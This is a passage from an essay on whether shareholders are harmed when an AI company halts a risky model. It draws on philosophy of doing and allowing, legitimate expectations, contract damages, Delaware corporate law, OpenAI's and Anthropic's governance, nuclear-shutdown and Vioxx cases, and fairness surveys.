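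John Christman divides ownership into control of a thing, which includes using, managing and destroying it, and the right to income from it. Woollard says her concept of belonging has much in common with control. Ben mostly has rights to income, while the company controls the computers. So the computers seem to belong to the company in her sense, and the company allows Ben's loss when it stops using them for the project.

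In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), the legal scholar Lynn Stout argued that a company is a legal person that owns its own property, and that shareholders own only shares, which are a kind of contract with the company. On this view, the company's computers belong to the company, though many people would say they belong to the shareholders. In an earlier article, she also argued from options theory. Once a company has borrowed money, we can describe its shareholders as owners who may hand the company over to the lenders if things go badly. But we can equally describe the lenders as owners who have given the shareholders a right to buy the company by repaying the debt. Both descriptions fit the same payments, so the payments don't show who the owner is.

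Julian Velasco's *Shareholder Ownership and Primacy* (2010) defends the traditional view that shareholders own the corporation. Henry Hansmann's *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) also gives it some support, since it defines a firm's owners as the people who have the rights both to control the firm and to receive its remaining earnings. Shareholders usually have both rights, and they exercise control by electing the directors. Someone who takes this side can say that shareholders own the firm despite the limits on their control, just as a landlord owns her building despite planning rules.

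This dispute matters less to Ben than we might expect, because he has no individual right to have the work continue, whichever side is correct. If shareholders own the company together, a halt is a decision by the group, acting through its directors, about its own property. Similarly, if five friends own a fishing boat and four vote to keep it in harbour because of a storm warning, the fifth loses a day's catch, but the others have not taken his boat. The comparison is weaker when a few founders hold most of the votes, because calling the decision the group's is then rather misleading. The dispute would matter a good deal if a director destroyed a model without authority, since on Velasco's view he would be destroying something that belonged to the shareholders.

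### When an expectation gives someone a claim

People can sometimes justifiably complain about losing what they didn't yet own. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), says that when a just system announces a reward for doing something, people who do it are entitled to the reward, whether or not they deserve it in some deeper sense. We may say after a match that the losing side deserved to win, but the winners are still entitled to the championship. Rawls calls the expectation of such a reward legitimate because it rests on the public rules of a just scheme. Allen Buchanan raised a difficulty for this view in 1975. Just institutions may have to change when conditions change, and people who planned their lives around the old rules will then lose out. We need to know how much their plans should count against the change.

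Alexander Brown's theory puts more weight on who is responsible for the expectation. If a council tells a shopkeeper that she won't need a licence, and she spends her savings on stock, the council may owe her something even if no law guaranteed what it told her. Brown's theory concerns public bodies, but a company can lead people to expect things in much the same way.

Philosophers have developed these ideas furthest in the debate about climate change, because policies to cut emissions can make coal mines, oil reserves and power stations worthless. Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha argue that people can have legitimate expectations about continuing to emit greenhouse gases, even when they emit more than a fair share, because they have built their lives around doing so. On their view, governments should consider these expectations when deciding how to cut emissions. Fergus Green's *Legal Transitions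 without Legitimate Expectations* (2020) argues that we should decide who gets help without appealing to such expectations. One reason to be wary of them is that everyone knows laws change, so an owner can't assume that today's law will last. If we say she had a right to rely on it, we may be assuming what we meant to prove.

The debate suggests four tests, which concern who created the expectation, whether it was reasonable, what people did in reliance on it, and whether what they expected was just. These tests can conflict, because the person with the more reasonable expectation isn't always the one who loses most by having relied on it. Suppose a government closes two coal power stations in 2030. One owner built hers in 1965, when the government was asking for more electricity and few people foresaw limits on carbon dioxide. The other bought his in 2015, more than 20 years after governments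 had signed the United Nations climate convention, and paid a low price because buyers feared it would close. She has a much stronger case on the first two tests. But she recovered the cost of her power station decades ago, so her reliance loss may be small, while he may still owe the bank most of what he paid.

The test of justice can override the others. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The law had encouraged the owners' expectations, and many had borrowed heavily relying on those expectations, but that gave them no moral claim to profit from other people's labour. The coal owners' position is less extreme, because burning coal also supplied a service that almost everyone used.

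### A promise, a warning and a danger to others

Suppose a founder tells a large conference that her company will finish its new model by next summer, whatever happens. She has created an expectation, but a reasonable listener knows that technical projects fail, so he can expect only that she will make a serious effort and isn't already planning to stop. If an engineer sells her house to join the project, and a supplier builds a factory to serve it, they have reliance losses, which we can measure by the cost of the move and the factory. They therefore have a stronger complaint than someone who heard the speech, did nothing and is merely disappointed. But the engineer's complaint doesn't entitle her to the fortune she hoped to make from her shares.

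If the company had also said that it would stop any project that failed its safety tests, Ben could reasonably expect it to go on if the model passed. If the model failed and the company stopped, it would be doing what it said it would do, and only the test result would disappoint him. He would have a real complaint if the directors used a power to stop for safety in order to help a rival they secretly owned. He might also have one if they invented a much stricter test after selling him the share, although new evidence of danger could justify that.

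Ben would have a weaker complaint if the project could make money only by endangering people who had not agreed to the risk. A partner in a burglary can't demand his share of the jewellery from a burglar who turns back at the door, even if the burglar promised it to him. Ben is far less blameworthy than the partner, especially if nobody told him about the danger. In that case he might have a claim against whoever misled him, but he would still have no right to demand that the company endanger the public.

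This argument may cover only part of what Ben loses. Suppose that, before the decision, the company could have made a safer version of the product, and a share would then have been worth $180. The other $120 of Ben's $300 depended on exposing people to the extra danger, and he could not legitimately expect the company to earn it for him. If the company abandons the project and his share falls to $40, he can still ask why it gave up the $140 between $180 and $40.

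Applying the test also requires a view about which risks are unjust. Airlines and carmakers endanger people who have not individually agreed to the risk, and their shareholders may legitimately expect a return. A company may also be wrong about its own project. If later research shows that an abandoned model was harmless, Ben was hoping for something innocent, and whether he has a complaint depends on how carefully the company looked at the evidence it had.

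### Money that the company asked for

The best case for investors starts from the fact that they gave something up because the company described a project and asked them to pay for it, whereas the villagers received a gift. T. M. Scanlon defends a principle for such situations in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If we deliberately or carelessly lead someone to expect that we will do something, and have good reason to think that she will suffer a significant loss if we don't, we must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, even if we never promised anything. We might satisfy this principle by warning her in time or by compensating her.

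Woollard similarly says that if the villagers have come to rely on the interest, the woman may have to give them notice before she withdraws her money, even though withdrawing it only allows the harm. Notice would also help the engineer, who could look for another job before selling her house. It helps shareholders much less, because the price falls as soon as the news is out. If the company warned Ben privately and he sold at $300, he would only pass the loss to the buyer. A warning is useful to a shareholder mainly before he buys, so a company that wants to be able to stop should say so when it asks for money.

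Some investors also can't protect themselves by spreading their risk. A fund can own shares in several AI companies, and when one of them stops a project, the others may gain its customers. An employee whose savings are all in shares she can't yet sell doesn't have this option. A pension saver may never have chosen to invest in the company, if her fund automatically buys shares in every large listed company. These people need help more than the diversified fund does, but on Woollard's account, needing something doesn't make it belong to them.

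Kai Draper would give need a larger role. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* discusses a case in which you drive your car away while someone is sheltering behind it from gunfire. Draper thinks you harm him unjustly if you only want to protect the paintwork, because his need gives him a right to the car that outweighs yours, but not if you need the car to save your own life. Woollard replies that your reason affects whether you may drive away, not whether you do harm or allow it. If Draper is right, an employee facing ruin might have some right against a company that stopped its project for a trivial reason, but a much weaker one against a company that stopped because people might die.

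These points mean the company has duties to be honest, to warn people early and perhaps to help those it has led into hardship. They don't show that investors have a claim to the project itself. An employer who persuades someone to move across the country and then closes the office may owe him his moving costs, but the employee can't insist that the office stay open.

### Consent to a known risk

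The company may reply that investors knew it might stop and bought the shares anyway. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which nobody chooses. His example of option luck was buying a stock that rises, while being in the path of a meteorite is brute luck. A halt that the company had warned of seems to be option luck for anyone who chose to buy the shares.

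Investors may also have paid less for their shares because of the risk that the project would be abandoned. Suppose a share is worth $300 if the company is certain to continue the project and $40 if it abandons it. Buyers who know that there is a 25% chance of abandonment should pay only 0.75 × $300 + 0.25 × $40 = $235, which gives them a $65 discount for bearing the risk. If the company hides the risk and a buyer pays $300, it has induced him to overpay by $65. That is a loss even if the project goes ahead, because he paid for a certainty that he didn't get. His complaint about the hidden risk is separate from any objection to the halt.

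An investor who consents to a risk can still be harmed by it, just as a boxer who agrees to a fight can still leave it with a broken jaw. The boxer's consent shows at most that his opponent didn't wrong him, and only if the opponent kept to the rules. Similarly, an investor who accepts the risk that a project will be halted for safety has not accepted the risk that directors will use safety as an excuse to enrich themselves.

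Consent also depends on what the investor could understand and refuse. Anthropic's filing contains 93 pages of risks, and few small investors will have read them all, so a clear sentence about pauses would be better evidence of consent near the front than in the middle. Somebody who invested before the company adopted its policy on halting didn't agree to it by buying, and selling may have been impractical by the time she heard of it. The pension saver may have agreed only to let a fund choose for her. Her consent is weaker than Ben's, though her loss is likely to be smaller.

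Even weak consent is often more than the public has given. A person who has never heard of the company can't sell her exposure to a dangerous model, and she received no discount for bearing that risk. So an investor who argues that 93 pages of warnings aren't enough to bind him will find it hard to argue that the company may impose a serious danger on people it never asked.

### Is the argument circular?

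Woollard relies on facts about belonging even more than McMahan does, so Persson and Savulescu's objection to his use of property applies to her too. A critic could add that the distinction becomes useless. If we already know that Ben had no claim to the project, we know that the company may stop it without wronging him, and calling the halt "allowing harm" adds nothing. Woollard describes an objection of this type in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, that our classifications of conduct as doing or allowing are "capricious or circular", and she attributes a version of it to Kagan. Howard-Snyder's question about the upper half of the body is relevant again here, because we explain nothing if we say that rights against interference are special just because people have them.

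Woollard replies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm ought to depend on what belongs to whom, because it concerns whether one person intrudes on another. She cites a case of McMahan's in which a man steals a wallet to pay for an operation he needs to avoid disfigurement. The owner chases him and takes the wallet back, and the thief is disfigured. The owner has only allowed this harm, but he would have done it if the money had belonged to the man who needed the operation. As with the parents who withhold their own food from their baby, whether someone does or allows harm doesn't settle whether their conduct is permissible. For example, Bob may have to leave his own car in the boulder's path if he has no urgent need of it.

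She also considers whether our bodies might belong to us in another way that ignores the difference between doing and allowing harm. Other people would then have to protect my body as strictly as they must avoid damaging it. But that would put their bodies at my service, so they would lose the authority over their own bodies that I was supposed to have over mine. Her answer to Howard-Snyder is that a right against harm, unlike a right to help, can be strong without taking over other people's lives.

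The reply works well for bodies, because hardly anyone disputes that Victor's body is his, but it is less helpful with shares. Woollard says that her theory is compatible with many views about what belongs to whom, and that disagreements about doing and allowing are often disagreements about belonging. Ben and the company disagree about what belongs to whom, so we have to look at facts settled before the halt, such as what Ben bought and what the company agreed to do.

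The distinction, then, adds a little to the facts about ownership. Suppose the company can protect the public either by abandoning its own project or by scrapping a machine it rents from Ben, and Ben would lose $260 either way. Ben owns the machine but not the project, so under the doctrine the company needs a stronger reason to scrap the machine, even though the losses are equal. But we can't use the doctrine to work out who owns the project. If the company had given Ben a right to have the project finished, then on Woollard's account the command that stopped it might do him harm, even though the engineer would have typed the same words and Ben would have lost the same $260.

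## What contracts, charters and courts say investors are owed

If the company had promised Ben that it would finish the project, he would have had more than a hope that it would. Companies make promises in contracts, charters and the documents they give investors, and judges have had to decide what happens when a company breaks a promise or stops a project it never promised to finish. Courts sometimes award people the value of a gain they never had, so a company may owe someone for a missed profit.

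### The price of a broken promise

In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), Lon Fuller and William Perdue distinguished three interests that a court might protect when someone breaks a contract. Suppose a hospital pays an AI company $10 million in advance for a specially trained model and spends another $4 million adapting its computers. The model would be worth $25 million to the hospital, but the company decides the model is dangerous and never delivers it.

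| Interest | What the court tries to do | Payment to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Return what the hospital gave the company | $10 million |
| Reliance | Put the hospital back where it was before the contract | $14 million |
| Expectation | Put the hospital where the finished model would have put it | $25 million |

The hospital has spent $14 million, and with the model it would have ended up $11 million richer than before the contract. A payment of $25 million covers both the spending and the lost gain. American and British courts normally award this full amount, called the expectation measure, so they would make the company pay the $11 million even though the hospital never had it.

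Fuller and Perdue called expectation damages, which give the promisee the value of what was promised, a "queer kind of 'compensation'". They thought courts had the strongest reason to order restitution, because when one person loses a dollar and another keeps it, the gap between them grows by two dollars. Compensation for reliance came next, since the promisee has at least lost something. One explanation for awarding expectation damages as well is that, in an economy that runs on credit, people can sell an enforceable promise or borrow against it, so breaking it damages something they already have. Fuller and Perdue saw that this explanation is circular, because the promise has that value partly because courts enforce it.

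They found practical reasons more convincing. A hospital that signs with one company turns others away and may be unable to prove what their offers were worth. Awarding the hospital the gain it was promised roughly covers that hidden loss and makes people more willing to plan around contracts. These reasons hold even if missing a gain is not the same as being injured. But they don't help Ben much. He can sell his share, as the hospital might sell its contract, but part of the share's price is for profits that nobody has promised.

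Even a customer that was promised a model, like the hospital, can usually claim only money if the company stops, because courts rarely order anyone to carry out long and complicated work. To recover lost profit, the hospital has to prove it with reasonable certainty, which is hard for a product that nobody has used before. Many contracts also limit what either side can recover.

People who relied on an assurance can sometimes recover their losses without a contract. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a supermarket chain assured a Wisconsin baker that $18,000 would be enough to get him a store. He sold his bakery and prepared to move, but the chain kept raising the sum. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the chain liable for what Hoffman had lost by relying on the assurance, but not for the profits of the store he never opened. An engineer who sold her house after an AI company gave her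 a specific assurance might make a similar claim. She would have to show that the company meant her to rely on it, which would be difficult if she had only heard a speech at a conference.

### What a share promises

A bond works like the hospital's contract. If a company borrows $100 at 8% interest for a year, it owes the lender $108. The $8 is a gain the lender has not yet made, but the lender can still sue for it.

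A share contains no such promise. Buyers of Anthropic's Class A stock should not expect dividends "in the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Directors normally decide whether to pay a dividend, and shareholders can't demand one until the board declares it. Once a Delaware company's board declares a dividend, the company owes it as a debt. If Ben's board declared a dividend of $5 and abandoned the project the next morning, he could demand the $5 but not the $260 his share had lost in value.

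None of the three contract interests covers that $260. Someone who buys new shares gets what she paid for when the company issues them, so the company has nothing to return. Ben paid the previous owner, who also kept his side of the bargain by handing over the share. Ben relied on the project continuing, but the company would owe him for his reliance loss only if it had given him an assurance he was entitled to act on.

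### "In the spirit of a donation"

Until 2025, OpenAI's investors put money into a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains. OpenAI was unusually blunt with investors, telling them that they could lose everything they put in and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. Its duty to its mission, to make sure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, took precedence over profit.

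Unlike donors, OpenAI's investors stood to profit, and the terms allowed the earliest of them to receive up to 100 times their money. But they had agreed in advance that the company could put safety ahead of their returns, so they would find it hard to argue that a halt for safety denied them something OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI's investors had more influence than their documents gave them. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, which seemed likely to destroy a valuation of more than $80 billion. Time reports that Microsoft, other investors and staff who held shares pressured the board, and Altman was back within five days. The legal scholar Jesse Fried argues that the directors "not only put investors at risk" but also damaged the cause of safety, according to Fortune (2026). He may be right about both, but the terms allowed the board to put investors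 at risk, so doing so didn't break a promise to them.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its directors. The new shareholders have a better claim on the profits than the old investors had, but their position on safety decisions is weaker than in most public benefit corporations. The Delaware attorney general, who had to be satisfied before the change could go ahead, obtained a commitment that directors deciding questions of safety and security would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee can also halt the release of a model, and shareholders can't complain that it gave their financial interests too little weight, because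 it is supposed to ignore them.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2, 10 and 17. US regulators declared it effective on November 18, and the shares have traded on Nasdaq since the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The amendments did not change the main terms that affect a halt. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) still describes the company as "required to balance" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its public purpose. Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, have to consider stockholders' financial interests even when deciding whether a model is safe.

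The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, has no share of the profits, and its trustees must be financially disinterested, so a long halt would cost them nothing. The founders would lose a great deal, because although their controlling share has no economic rights, they also own ordinary stock. Each kept a stake worth more than $18 billion at the top of the expected price range, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

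Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurt shareholders in the near term, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. It also said that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed," according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On the first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. People who bought shares in the offering did so before he made this statement, but they already had the warnings in the filing.

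These warnings became more specific as the listing approached. In the first amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules. Sharma explains that under the same policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on arguing that Anthropic adds little to the danger other companies are already creating.

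Very few shareholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma found that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing, and must keep that much until the case ends. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. An investor with only one share could not sue the trustees for breaking the agreement, whether the complaint was that they chose directors who will never release anything or directors who will release everything. That investor would still have other legal remedies, since the threshold applies only to the trust agreement.

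Shareholders may once have had a more direct way to resist the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presented a supermajority vote of stockholders as a safeguard against the trustees. thezvi concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the support of employees. Ordinary buyers of Class A stock play little part in either check, so they depend mainly on the directors' duty to weigh their interests.

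### $900 billion of promises to suppliers

Anthropic's promises to suppliers are much firmer. The November 2 amendment to the filing listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

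Anthropic may not have to pay all of this money. About $213.8 billion falls under agreements that can be terminated or that depend on unmet conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a commentary for investors. Without that amount, the November 2 total would be roughly $680 billion. But the total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements without fixed sums, National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports. The commitments also grew quickly. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, reached $120.5 billion and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

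A short pause need not break any of these promises. Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sales in November raised about $117.6 billion more before fees. The total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion due in the first year. A company that stops training a new model can also keep selling its existing ones, and Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter.

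A halt of several years could leave Anthropic unable to pay what it owes, especially if it also withdrew the models it was selling. Business Today puts the payments due by 2030 at more than $450 billion, and Anthropic's cash would cover only a little over half of that, even if it spent nothing on staff. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could put Anthropic in default on its financing agreements, because its income depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed. A government order to stop might excuse Anthropic from some contracts, but a company that chooses to stop normally still owes its debts, however responsible the choice was.

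If a long halt left Anthropic unable to pay, Google could lose money as both a shareholder and a supplier. Its shares in Anthropic might become worthless without anyone breaking a promise about them, but each missed payment under its computing contract, now worth about $121.3 billion, would be a breach. A US bankruptcy court could let Anthropic give up the contract, but Google would have a claim for damages, normally reduced by what it could earn by renting the machines to someone else. Google would share whatever money was available with other creditors, and shareholders would get something only if the creditors had been paid in full.

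A board considering a long halt therefore has to weigh both its shareholders' disappointment and the promises the company may break to people who accepted a fixed payment so that they would not have to bet on the project. The danger to the public could still justify breaking those promises, but the company would have done better to keep enough cash for a halt, or to negotiate a right to cancel, before it signed the contracts.

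### How judges review a decision to give up profit

Most large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. If a shareholder sues the directors, arguing that they should have made more money, judges there apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges presume that the directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder can show otherwise, for example by proving that a director had a personal interest in the decision, the court won't replace the board's judgment with its own.

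*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how much discretion this leaves directors. Philip Wrigley owned about 80% of the company that owned the Chicago Cubs baseball team, and refused to install lights at its stadium. Nearly every other major league team played night games, and the Cubs were losing money. William Shlensky, a minority shareholder, sued, alleging that Wrigley refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeal court rejected the claim because Shlensky had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. It relied partly on Delaware decisions, since the company was incorporated there. The judges also thought a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team.

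The usual example on the other side is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). The company had a surplus of about $112 million, but Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends and planned to build a huge new plant and sell cars more cheaply. He said openly that he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million. But it refused to stop the new plant because the judges did not consider themselves business experts.

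Even *Dodge* helps Ben less than it seems to. The court made Ford distribute money that the company already had and didn't need, but it didn't make him pursue a profitable project he had decided against. If an AI company abandoned its model and then kept billions of dollars it had no plan for, *Dodge* might help shareholders get some of the money, but it would not help them get the model finished.

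Delaware judges have also said that an ordinary company may not disregard its stockholders' interests altogether. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Craigslist's controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's community culture. The court struck the defence down because they had not shown that it served stockholders' value. Directors of an ordinary company would therefore be wise to explain that a dangerous release might lead to lawsuits or drive customers away. That explanation will often be true, since injuring the public is usually bad for business, but the rule forces directors to describe a concern for other people as a concern for profit.

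Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly give the public benefit as a reason for stopping a project. Delaware's statute requires them to balance the interests that Anthropic lists. It treats them as having met their duty to stockholders if their balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgement could approve it. A board that studied the test results and asked what a delay would cost before stopping the project would almost certainly meet this standard, though it might not if its chair secretly owned a rival.

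The statute also limits who can sue over how directors strike that balance. To sue, shareholders in a listed company must together hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million was about 20,600 shares. Ada and Ben couldn't sue over a decision like this on their own, though a large pension fund easily could.

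Shareholders may still have a moral complaint when a board is foolish. Judges defer to directors partly because judges know less about business, and partly because directors who feared being sued over every failure would take too few risks. Their deference doesn't mean that a board's decision was right. But the rule does show that shareholders buy into a system in which directors may turn down profit, and that they can know this before they buy.

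### Cancelled reactors in Pennsylvania and closed ones in Germany

Courts have considered stopped projects in the nuclear industry, though the investors were suing over a government's actions. In 1967 Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined a group that planned to build seven nuclear units. The group cancelled four of them in 1980, after the oil crisis and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the prospects for nuclear power. By then Duquesne had spent about $34.7 million on its share of the cancelled units and Pennsylvania Power about $9.6 million. Pennsylvania's regulator found that the companies had acted prudently throughout and let them recover the money from customers over ten years. But the state had passed a law against charging customers for plants that were not in use, and its highest court held that the law barred the companies from recovering the money this way.

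In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court decided that the state had not taken the companies' property without fair payment. It considered the total return that the regulator allowed each company, not whether customers had paid for each investment. Not recovering the investments from customers reduced Duquesne's allowed annual revenue by only about 0.4% and the other company's by 0.5%, and shareholders could still expect a reasonable return on the business as a whole. The Court added that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it kept switching its rules so that investors bore the losses from bad investments but never received the gains from good ones.

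A 2002 German law gave each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce before closing. In late 2010, parliament extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. Within months of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged these changes in the Federal Constitutional Court.

In December 2016 the court upheld most of the law. Closing the plants was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired them for itself. The companies could claim nothing for the 12 extra years themselves, because parliament had granted these for political reasons and the companies had not earned them through work or spending. But the court ordered the legislature to deal with investments made between October 2010 and March 2011 in legitimate reliance on the extension. It also objected that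 RWE and Vattenfall could not use up a substantial part of the electricity allowances they had held since 2002. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, mostly for unused allowances and partly for the wasted investments.

The two decisions differ partly because the courts asked different questions and the states had behaved differently. The American judges asked whether the companies' overall return was still adequate, so a small loss on one project hardly mattered. The German judges looked separately at what the state had given, what it had encouraged and what companies had spent as a result. Pennsylvania had only refused to make customers pay for reactors that the companies had chosen to cancel. Germany had encouraged companies to plan for longer operation, then reversed its policy less than six months later.

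The German ruling closely follows the distinction between reliance and expectation. A company that replaced a turbine because of the extension could seek compensation for the turbine, but not for all the earnings it might have made from it during the extra 12 years. The older allowances had stronger protection because they came from a settlement in which the companies accepted an end to nuclear power. This resembles the moral view that the source of an expectation matters, though the court was applying the German constitution rather than a theory of legitimate expectations.

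An AI company that stops its own project is more like the Pennsylvania utilities than the German government. Its shareholders would be in the utilities' position if they asked customers or taxpayers to cover the loss. The German case is a better guide to what a government might owe if it encouraged companies to build huge data centres and then banned the models those centres were built for. Neither case shows what a company owes its own investors, because in both the company and its investors were on the same side.

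### The withdrawal of Vioxx

Investors who sue their company after it withdraws a product usually accuse it of having lied. The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published the following year found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx damaged it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes. Its shares fell about 27% in a day.

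Shareholders claimed that Merck had misled them about the danger of Vioxx while selling it, not that it should have kept a harmful drug on the market. Merck denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2016 to pay $830 million, plus legal costs, to settle. The claim covered people who had bought shares between May 1999 and October 2004. Those who had bought before May 1999 and still held their shares lost just as much per share when Merck withdrew the drug, but they had not paid a price raised by the alleged deception.

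Suppose Ada and Ben's company hid a serious safety problem after Ada bought her share but before Ben bought his. Ben paid $300 for a share that would have cost $235 had buyers known the truth, so he overpaid by $65, and his claim starts from that sum. When the company reveals the problem and abandons the project, Ada and Ben each lose $260, but Ada has no such claim because the deception did not affect what she paid. The halt may reveal Ben's loss and help him prove it, but the company wronged him earlier, when it misled him.

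US law also lets Anthropic's new shareholders sue if the registration statement under which their shares were issued contained an important falsehood, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A warning in the statement that Anthropic might delay some releases would be a poor defence if the company had already decided to cancel a major model and concealed it, but quite a good one if the model's danger was discovered only after the sale.

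The company pays for a settlement with money that indirectly belongs to its current shareholders. Ada would help pay Ben his $65, although she deceived nobody and lost as much from the halt as he did. The law accepts this partly because having to pay gives companies a reason to be honest, and a court may reasonably choose a rule for that purpose without deciding what Ada deserves.

Legal time limits are another reason not to read moral duties directly from court decisions. In 2010 the US Supreme Court rejected Merck's argument that its shareholders had waited too long to sue. If they had missed the deadline, they would have lost their right to the money, but deceiving them would have been no more acceptable. The documents and rulings are better evidence of what people agreed to than of moral duties. A bond shows that the company promised a fixed payment, and Anthropic's filing shows that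 it promised shareholders neither a profit nor an uninterrupted series of new models.

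## Experiments on losses, forgone gains and judgements of harm

People often feel that a company has taken something from them even when it has kept all its promises. Experiments by psychologists and economists on when people feel this help explain why Ben might call a halt a loss while the company calls it a missed gain. The experiments also raise a doubt about the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which some philosophers suspect appeals to us only because we react more strongly to losses than to missed gains.

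### Pay cuts and cancelled bonuses

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether various business decisions were fair. In one story, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of those who heard it thought this unfair. Several stories had two versions, and no respondent heard both. The company takes something away in one version and stops adding something in the other, though the difference in money is about the same.

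| Situation | Taking away | Judged unfair | No longer adding | Judged unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment, small profit | 7% pay cut, no inflation | 62% | 5% raise, 12% inflation | 22% |
| Shortage of a popular car | Dealer charges $200 above list price | 71% | Dealer ends a $200 discount | 42% |
| Business stops growing | 10% pay cut | 61% | Company cancels a 10% annual bonus | 20% |

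A 5% raise when prices go up by 12% leaves workers able to buy about 6% less, which is nearly as bad as a 7% pay cut with steady prices. Losing a 10% bonus reduces a worker's total pay by about 9%. Yet about three times as many people objected to the pay cuts as to the raise below inflation or the lost bonus. Between 98 and 130 people heard each version.

Kahneman and colleagues explain these results by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and object more to a loss than to missing an equal gain. This is convincing for the inflation story, where people seem to have paid more attention to the figure on the payslip than to what it would buy. It is less convincing for the bonus story, because people may have been responding to how much the workers could count on the money. Employers often make bonuses depend on how well the business is doing, and this business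 had stopped growing, so the workers had less reason to count on the bonus than on their wages.

### How past terms become entitlements

The reference point in these stories is usually the terms on which people last dealt with each other. In another pair of questions, a photocopying shop has paid its one employee $9 an hour for six months. A nearby factory closes, and other shops start hiring reliable workers at $7. If the owner cuts the employee's pay to $7, 83% think it unfair. If the employee leaves and the owner pays $7 to a replacement, who has never earned $9 for the job, only 27% do.

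Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people treat workers and customers as entitled to the terms they are used to, and companies as entitled to their usual profit. When a company in an area of severe unemployment cut wages by 5%, 77% of respondents thought it unfair if the company was making money, but 32% did if it was losing money. So people accept a company cutting wages to protect its profit, but object if it uses its workers' weak position to increase its profit.

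"Entitlement" here means what people feel they are owed, which may differ from what anyone actually owes them. Kahneman and colleagues say that past terms become a reference point because they are normal, "not necessarily because" they are just, and that people can get used to terms that seemed unfair at first. When they call something fair, they mean only that a substantial majority thinks so. Surveys like these could help a company predict how angry its investors will be about a halt, but they can't show that it owes the investors anything, because people can get used to income they have no right to, as British slave owners did.

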